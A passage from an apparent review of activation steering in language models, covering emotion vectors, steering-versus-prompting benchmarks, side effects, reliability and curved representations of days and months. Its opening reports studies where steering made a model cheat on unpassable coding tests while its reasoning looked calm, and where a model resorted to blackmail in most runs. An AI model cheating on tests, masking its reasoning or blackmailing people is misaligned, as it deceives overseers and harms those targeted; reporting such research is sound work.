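Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Going from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, with pushes of up to 10% of the typical length, raised the model's cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model's written reasoning filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as readily, but its reasoning seemed composed and methodical and showed no sign of the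 change.

Emotion vectors also have side effects. *The Geometry of Yes* points out that subtracting vectors for positive emotions such as "loving" made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. In terms of the odds formula, the vector has a positive dot product with more than one kind of answer. The behavioural experiments have no equivalent of Park and colleagues' matrix to remove the unwanted part.

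*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a follow-up on Google's Gemma 3 12B, shows more clearly than the preference experiment that a direction that predicts behavior may not be useful for steering it. The model resorted to blackmail in about two-thirds of its runs on the same prompt. One direction in its hidden states distinguished the runs that would end in blackmail from those that wouldn't, but standard ways of steering along this direction failed to control the outcome. Steering along another direction, from calm to desperate, could make blackmail more or less frequent. The first direction may reflect a decision that the model has already made elsewhere, in which case steering along it would come too late to change the outcome.

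## How reliably steering works

Most of these demonstrations cover one model and a few concepts, so they show that steering can work but not how often it does. They also rarely compare steering with simply asking for the behaviour in the prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using concepts taken from the automatic labels of SAE features.

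### Steering against prompting

The steering methods learned each concept from 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and Gemma itself wrote the half that didn't. Gemma then answered ten ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. If the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, a good answer had to bring in the bridge and still do what the instruction asked. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and a harmonic mean combined them:

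score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. Fluent answers that never mention the bridge therefore score zero, as does a page that only repeats the word *bridge*. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. The prompting baseline put a request for the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, before the instruction.

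They also tested detection, measured as the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
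| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every vector at steering, while the difference of means, about the simplest method in the table, was as good as anything at detection. The two columns have little to do with each other. Probe weights detect concepts as well as the difference of means does and steer less than half as well. Choosing SAE features with the labelled examples made them far better detectors and slightly worse for steering. (The detection test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.)

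Two criticisms concern the concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that concepts taken from SAE features are often very narrow, and that the instructions should have been designed to test particular concepts rather than sampled at random. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the poor results of SAEs to the labels. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. The features then steered nearly as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Some of that improvement probably arises because their procedure discards features that have little influence on the output.

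Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable when testing whether a direction encodes a concept, but it matters less to someone who just wants the model to mention the bridge.

### Vectors that imitate a prompt

A prompt changes hidden states too, and the change is easy to measure. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering instruction in front of it and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a vector v together with a gate that sets the size of the push from the hidden state itself:

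new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × max(0, w · old hidden state + b) × v

Where the weighted sum in the brackets is negative, the token gets no push. In the version that did best, training adjusts w, b and v at every layer until the hidden states resemble the ones that a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte compared it with other methods on the layer-20 concepts:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
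|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate a prompt, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| The same, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Gated vector, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes a vector for each request) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Prompting no longer has the top score. Its lead over the difference of means is weak evidence about the limits of adding one vector, because a better-trained vector at the same layer nearly tripled the score on the larger model. That vector did much worse on the smaller model, but a different training method reached 0.606 there with a single vector.

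The gated vectors lead by only 0.045 points on the larger model. The baseline seems reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it and got 1.079. The lead is bigger on the smaller model, but Heyman and Vandeputte report that the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

### What a stronger push costs

In the original benchmark, raising the strength lowered the relevance score for every steering method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and looked for damage beyond relevance and fluency, measuring knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Whenever a method that edits hidden states expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, it also did more damage on average.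 On the larger model, the gated vectors raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures, each rescaled to a common range.

That average weights all eleven measures equally, and the methods rank differently on each of them, so someone who cares only about mathematics might choose differently. The individual losses are more informative. These are for Gemma 2 2B, in points on the 0-to-2 scales, with vectors made from English examples:

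| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gated vector, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

For every point of concept gained in English, prompting loses 0.12 points of relevance, the gated vectors 0.37 and the difference of means 0.84. The last two columns show results for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. There, the difference of means added 0.31 points of concept, the same as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Checking only whether the concept appeared would miss these larger losses.

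Some of the damage depends on how the vector was trained. Heyman and Vandeputte tested two versions of their gated vectors on instructions about format and language. With either version, Gemma 2 9B followed about 71 to 72% of the instructions. The version trained only to make the desired answers more likely lowered the judge's coherence score from 96.6 to 82.3, while the version trained to match a prompt's hidden states lowered it only to 95.1.

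Steering vectors probably contain parts of other concepts besides the target, because general damage to the model can't explain all the side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. If every disturbance were equally harmful, the vector's sign wouldn't matter.

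### Answers that move the wrong way

An average can also hide failures on individual inputs. If a vector raises the log odds of the intended answer by 2 on 70 questions and lowers them by 1.3 on the other 30, the average is still a gain of about 1. In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that for many behaviours the effect varied widely from one question to the next and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Steering hardly changed some behaviours. They also found that how well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model.

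Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to make each vector. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Braun made a vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 new questions. The tests measured how fast the log odds rose with steering strength and what share of answers moved the wrong way.

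One predictor of how well steering works is how closely the differences between paired examples align. If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosines are only 0.32. Either average can be used as a steering vector, but the second is a poor match for both of its examples, which can't be seen from the vector alone. Across the 36 behaviours, higher average cosines went with larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant. In the six least steerable behaviours, the individual differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector.

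The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it:

d′ = distance between the two group means / typical spread within a group

If both groups have a bell-shaped distribution, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of the examples when d′ is 4 and 31% when it is 1. Higher values of d′ also predicted larger and more consistent effects.

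Vector length may explain part of the link with effect size. The more steerable behaviours also had longer difference vectors, and a longer vector pushes harder at the same strength setting. Length is less likely to explain the share of answers that move the wrong way, because a longer vector should strengthen a push in the wrong direction, not reverse it.

More examples wouldn't have helped much, because for most behaviours a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven different styles. The resulting vectors had clearly different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

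### Predicting success from the examples

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise = (length of the mean difference)² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

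Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall, which accounts for 58% of the variance. They compared it with the agreement among differences and with two more complex measures: manifold capacity, which reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, six models | Controlling for the question set | Controlling for the layer |
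|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement among differences | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

To find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from a known concept direction plus a random selection of other, overlapping directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of other directions present, and practically zero with how much the directions overlapped. This suggests that steering fails when the examples don't recover the true direction. But the artificial data contain a true direction by construction, so the experiment doesn't show whether every behaviour has one in a real model. All the tests on real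 models used multiple-choice questions, and they didn't check whether vectors with a high ratio do less damage to ordinary writing.

Steering may sometimes fail because the vector is added at the wrong layer. Wu and colleagues tuned the strength for every concept but not the layer, and in Gemma 2 9B the difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20 but 0.158 at layer 31. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) that a useful single direction often exists but takes many trials to find, because every combination of layer and strength has to be tested on real output. They found that the good layers tend to be those where the differences at the end of the prompt agree best. Searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

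Some concepts remained hard even with a better search. For these, the differences pointed in similar directions within a question, but their direction changed from one question to the next. The more it changed, the longer the search took (a correlation of 0.44) and the worse its best result was (−0.46). An average over many questions therefore fits none of them very well, whichever layer is chosen.

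### The cylindrical hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why even a good vector should work on one text and fail on another. They keep the idea that each concept is a straight direction but drop the requirement that independent concepts lie at right angles. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. If three concepts lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, for example, a push of 1 along the first also moves the text's representation by 0.5 along the second and −0.5 along the third.

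For any given text, an ideal change would turn its hidden state into that of a fluent version expressing the concept. Gao and colleagues call the line along this change the axis. The ideal change is a sum of many overlapping concepts whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A real steering vector comes from other texts, so it points slightly off the axis, and its perpendicular component doesn't cancel.

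If the ideal change for some text is (1, 0), the steering vectors (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.87 with it. They should therefore work equally well under a theory with a single concept direction. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, their effects can differ. If the upper side contains more of the target concept and the lower side more of its competitors, the first vector will bring out the concept early and the second will delay or suppress it. With more dimensions, the possible sideways directions form a circle around the axis, which gives the hypothesis its name. The favourable sectors of this circle differ from text to text. Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these sectors can't be reliably worked out from the steering vector and the ideal change, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change.

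They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from the AxBench collection, using Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector for each text. As they predicted, the output became more stable, but it took stronger steering to make the concept appear. The sideways part therefore helps bring out the concept as well as making the output less stable.

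In another experiment, they took pairs of texts with the same target concept and compared their ideal changes. If similar changes led to similar responses, the concept should have appeared at similar strengths in texts whose ideal changes had a high cosine similarity. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do more mundane explanations. The strength at which a judge first notices a concept is a noisy measurement, and enough noise would hide a real correlation. The first experiment is better evidence, although it doesn't show that the favourable sectors have the exact form the theory predicts.

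Under the cylindrical hypothesis, no fixed vector can suit every text, so the push has to adapt to the text. Better examples or training alone would not make a fixed vector reliable. Gao and colleagues attribute the variability to geometry "rather than solely" to imperfect vectors, and both explanations seem necessary. Training raised the score of a single fixed vector on Gemma 2 9B from 0.322 to 0.903, so many of the vectors in use are worse than they need to be. The successful predictions by Braun and by Bhattarai and Alhanai don't contradict the hypothesis, because they concern which behaviours are steerable on average, and Gao and colleagues say only that an individual text's response is unpredictable.

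### Random directions as controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's hidden states changes its output, so a change after steering doesn't by itself show that the direction means anything. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) included the comparison needed to test this in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained a probe to distinguish right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 other questions from the set.

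| Direction added | Change in error rate from one end of the strength range to the other |
|---|---|
| Learned from right and wrong answers | 9.1 percentage points |
| Random | −0.8 |
| Orthogonal to the learned direction | −0.3 |

With the learned direction, the error rate fell steadily by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% at strength −5 to 52% at strength +5. The standard error is about 2 points for a rate near 56% on 617 questions, so chance could easily explain the changes under the two controls but not the drop under the learned direction. The learned direction also did better than the orthogonal one in five more models, and its effect across all six ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

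The controls rule out that any push of this size would have done the same, but the effect is still small. Without steering, the model was wrong 56% of the time, and pushing towards correctness lowered this by only about 4 percentage points, even though the probe could rank a right answer above a wrong one 94% of the time. The direction may also be specific to misconceptions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA were little better than guessing on most other question sets, and the equivalent direction for one of those sets was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction (a cosine of 0.08). Cho and colleagues didn't test whether steering carries over to other question sets.

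In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given one, so the two controls test nearly the same thing. Yang and colleagues used a stricter control. They shuffled the examples into two arbitrary groups and took the difference of means as usual. The resulting vector comes from real hidden states and reflects how they normally vary, but it has no connection with the concept. Shuffling countries and capitals serves the same purpose in the analogy tests.

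### When to steer instead of prompting

Based on the measurements, a written prompt is a better choice than steering when the prompt works. Yang and colleagues recommend steering mainly because its strength can be adjusted, a control that prompts lack. Steering can express a concept more strongly than their prompts did, if the user accepts the side effects.

Steering can also do better on traits of character. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned their vectors for evil, sycophancy and invented facts until the answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared how strongly the traits came through on a scale of 0 to 100:

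| Model | Prompting | Gated vectors, every layer | Difference of means, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

The advantage is clear only for Qwen, where prompting was weakest, and the simple vectors used in most earlier demonstrations fall far short of it.

Prompting and steering also work together. On the format instructions, a prompt alone got Gemma 2 9B to comply 85.7% of the time, and adding a gated vector at one layer raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B the same combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Heyman and Vandeputte say steering might also be more resistant to prompt injection, where text in the input overrides the user's instructions, but they didn't test this.

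Prompting cannot replace steering in research, because a prompt can make a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge without revealing anything about how the model represents it.

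## Concepts that do not lie along a single direction

Adding a vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. This suits a concept that ranges between two extremes, such as rude and polite, but not the months of the year, which form a cycle in which December leads back to January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models represent months and weekdays as circles.

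### Days and months in a circle

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe each hidden state using only a few directions at a time. If a concept fills a plane, an SAE can often do this best by covering the plane with many similar directions, so that one of them lies close to any given point. They therefore grouped the directions of an SAE for GPT-2 by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. In one group's reconstructions, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

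Describing two unrelated concepts also takes two numbers, so Engels and colleagues set a stricter condition for a truly two-dimensional feature. They require that no rotation can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle meets this condition because a point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values.

GPT-2 has the circles but doesn't seem to use them for arithmetic. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, about what random guessing would give. Llama 3 8B got 29 right, and 143 of 144 on the equivalent task for months. To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the day's name with the average hidden state over all prompts, but with its position on the circle set to that of a different day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost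 as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about that other day.

When months are arranged in a circle, no fixed offset can mean "next month". If January is at (1, 0) and the months are spaced 30 degrees apart, April is at (0, 1) and July is at (−1, 0). The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is the exact opposite, (0.13, −0.5). Adding January's step to July gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closest to June rather than August.

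Averaging over the year doesn't help, because the twelve steps add up to zero. A difference of means between "next months" and "months" would be a vector of zeros, since both groups contain the same twelve words. A matrix works, however:

next month = R × month, where R has rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87)

R rotates every point by 30 degrees, so "next month" can be linear in the same sense as the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, even though no single offset takes every month to the next.

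### Waves from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the statistic unchanged.

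Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Let the PMI of a season with itself be 1, with a neighbouring season 0.2, and with the opposite season −0.6:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. Word embeddings keep the strongest patterns (eigenvectors) of such a matrix, and here the strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1.6. The first is a cosine wave with a period of one year, high in winter and low in summer. The second is a sine wave with the same period, high in spring and low in autumn. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89), equally spaced around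 a circle.

With twelve months there is room for faster waves. In the texts that Karkada and colleagues examined, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and the wave with n cycles a year then has a size proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²)

where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence fades. If σ is 1, the wave with two cycles a year is about half as large as the wave with one. The two largest components therefore draw a circle, and the smaller ones bend it up and down in further dimensions.

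Years don't wrap around, so their first wave rises from the earliest year to the latest, and the second rises and then falls. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open arc, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues predicted these shapes from the co-occurrence statistics and found them in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside language models.

The circle doesn't depend on the months occurring near one another. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia matrix, the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as *ski* and *beach* also have a season, so the time of year affects a large part of the matrix. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not. The model of two-valued attributes explains the same robustness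 in analogies, but here the attribute is continuous instead of binary. The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues combined both kinds of attribute in one model.

The theory covers only static word embeddings. It doesn't explain why, in a language model, the months' representations become arranged more nearly in a circle over successive layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

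### France and Spain on a curved surface

The same argument applies to places if nearby ones occur together in text more often than distant ones. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous American states. They calculated the patterns that would result if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states, and found similar patterns in word embeddings and in a language model. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, for example from east to west. They place the states on a sheet, and the patterns that vary faster bend it into other dimensions.

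A linear probe can still recover a map from such a sheet. *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a 2023 paper, describes the method. Its authors ran place names through Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted a matrix W so that

(latitude, longitude) ≈ hidden state × W

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of waves, and enough waves can add up to a straight line. According to a theorem by Karkada and colleagues, the bound on the probe's squared error falls as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components the probe can use. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

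A linear probe can recover positions exactly even when the offsets for equal steps point in different directions. Suppose that a place x units east of an origin has the vector (x, x²). These vectors lie on a parabola, but a probe can recover x from the first coordinate alone. The offset for a step east from −2 to −1 is (1, −3), and from 1 to 2 it is (1, 3). The probe measures both steps as one unit east, but the cosine between the offsets is −0.8.

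Paris is at 48.9° north and 2.4° east, and Madrid is at 40.4° north and 3.7° west, so an accurate probe must map the offset from Paris to Madrid to 8.5 degrees south and 6.1 degrees west. It should give a broadly similar result for the offset from Warsaw to Split in Croatia, which is also south and a little west. But if the surface bends between western and eastern Europe, the two offsets in the full embedding space needn't be parallel.

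The France–Spain parallelogram can hold even if "south-west" has no constant direction across the map. Each capital is inside its country, so the step from France to Spain and the step from Paris to Madrid cross nearly the same part of the surface, and its curvature would affect both in much the same way. However, geography is only one of several differences between France and Spain.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of major and minor chords stays roughly the same when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles in which neighbouring chords are a fifth apart, the "circle of fifths" of music theory. The average cosine between the predicted and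 measured positions was 0.98. For stars and constellations, the relevant distance is the angle between them in the sky, and the predicted patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Five of seven language models had these patterns in the expected order.

But the symmetry has to be present in the text. Four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens contained it, while 17 million tokens of Wikipedia didn't, mostly because the names of stars and constellations usually mean something else there. Storan and colleagues expect that many families of words have no such symmetry.

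### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line moves the representation off the curve. If the weekdays formed a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, in a region where no day lies. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this straight path with one that follows the curve.

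In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Its hidden states at layer 28 of 32 were averaged over all questions with the same answer, and a smooth curve was fitted through the averages. Manifold steering moves from one average to another by replacing the model's hidden state with successive points along this curve, while linear steering uses points on the straight line between the same two averages. Steering along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. With linear steering, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any day.

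To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

which is zero if they are identical. For each point on a steering path, they took the distance from the output to the nearest normal output, and added these distances up along the path.

| Task | Along the line | Along the curve |
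|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Steering along the curve kept the output 2.8 times closer to normal on average. Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment, starting from a path through normal outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation along the path they found, compared with 42% for a straight path.

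The straight and curved routes begin and end at the same points, so following the curve helps at intermediate steering strengths but not when someone only wants to change Monday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering causes incoherence and side effects because it pushes in a straight line while the representations are curved. But they tested only concepts whose order they knew in advance, with one-word answers. Nobody has fitted such a curve to sycophancy, and it is hard to say what the intermediate points would be.

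### A ring or seven points

A smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them are meaningful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the weekday experiment but changed the hidden state at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Moving the state steadily around the ring had little effect on the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days. They argue that transitions are smooth only at a late layer because a change there translates almost directly into word scores, whereas an early change passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it.

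Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the gaps between days on the ring could represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring might encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but clock times turned the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced similar shifts. When they moved the hidden state halfway towards the next day, the model's prediction of a train's departure time changed by about a minute. An equally large push outside the plane of the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

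Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the representation towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, weekdays seemed to spread into the gaps, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After correcting for this shift, Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters.

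These results are strong evidence against interpreting the weekday ring as continuous time. They may not apply to years, ages or places, because weekdays are seven separate values. They also do not rule out that models use the ring to calculate, although Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which a model had circular representations but added days by another method.

*MAxBench* provides a more practical comparison. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, took random points from a supposed representation of "days", inserted them into a model, and checked whether the output mentioned days, covered the whole week, stayed fluent and followed the instruction. The combined scores run from 0 to 2:

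| Model | Best single direction | Best flat subspace | Curve | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.33 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.73 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.80 |

The flat subspaces have up to four dimensions and are centred on the average hidden state for the concept. Using several directions instead of one improves the score far more than replacing the flat subspace with a curve. The test somewhat disadvantages single directions because it rewards variety, which one direction can hardly provide. The curve requires a known order, such as that of the days, so Appapogu and colleagues couldn't use it for countries or animals, where flat subspaces again beat single directions.

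### From a working vector to a representation

A vector that makes a model write about weddings is not necessarily the model's representation of weddings. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tests for this by breaking steering vectors down into SAE features. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the breakdown should reveal the feature for that concept.

Shukla tried this for 950 concepts from AxBench and a collection of security topics, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. Picking 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384, a common size for this model, would succeed 0.1% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

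The vectors calculated directly resembled some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on the output, but were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

One reading is that the vectors don't encode the concepts. A vector only has to change what the later layers do, and many vectors can do that equally well. If the later layers respond only to the first of a vector's two coordinates, then (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.32. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that a unique vector can't be identified from the output in such cases. In its experiments on several models and traits, steering kept 95 to 100% of its effect after a change at right angles to the original vector.

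*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for the same concept are almost at right angles when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. If both captured a single representation of the concept, they would be nearly parallel.

A vector can also encode something other than the concept it is named after. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B. This favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong, so the vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference. A model that is good at the task usually prefers the correct answer, so a test on a typical set of questions would not show whether a vector encodes correctness or the model's preference.

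The SAE may instead be a poor standard. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) give two reasons why SAE decompositions of steering vectors are misleading. First, SAEs are trained on hidden states, but a steering vector is usually a difference between hidden states, so it is unlike the training data. Second, SAE activations can't be negative. A vector that replaces French with Spanish might consist of a Spanish feature minus a French one, and an SAE can't represent the negative French feature.

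The dictionary may not contain the right direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, states the assumption behind SAEs, which is that hidden states are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each with a meaning people can recognise. If a concept is a circle, an SAE divides it among many features, so Shukla's test has no single feature to find. Features that people can interpret aren't necessarily good for steering either. Across 90 SAEs, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a weak rank correlation of about 0.3 between interpretability and usefulness for steering.

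Mayne and colleagues' objections apply to the breakdown into features, but they don't explain why the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the concept features, because a cosine can be negative and doesn't depend on how the SAE processes unfamiliar inputs. The features may have the wrong labels. A nearly perpendicular vector can also still contain some of the concept, since a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.1 to a feature adds 2 units of it. Hiding known features in artificial steering vectors would show how often the test finds them. If it missed most of them, the 0.4% would be weak evidence about real vectors.

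Under either reading, successful steering is evidence about what a vector causes, but showing that the model itself uses that vector for the concept requires further evidence.

### Straight directions and curved structure

The circles are largely compatible with the idea of semantic directions, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions define a plane. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are "linear" in this sense and object only to the claim that every concept has one dimension. They found the circles by grouping single directions from an SAE. They found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they could not say whether more exist.

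Directions also describe Gupta and colleagues' clusters quite well. Each weekday has its own direction from the centre, and the distance along it reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. For concepts with two or a few separate values, a curve through the points may add only stretches between them that the model never uses.

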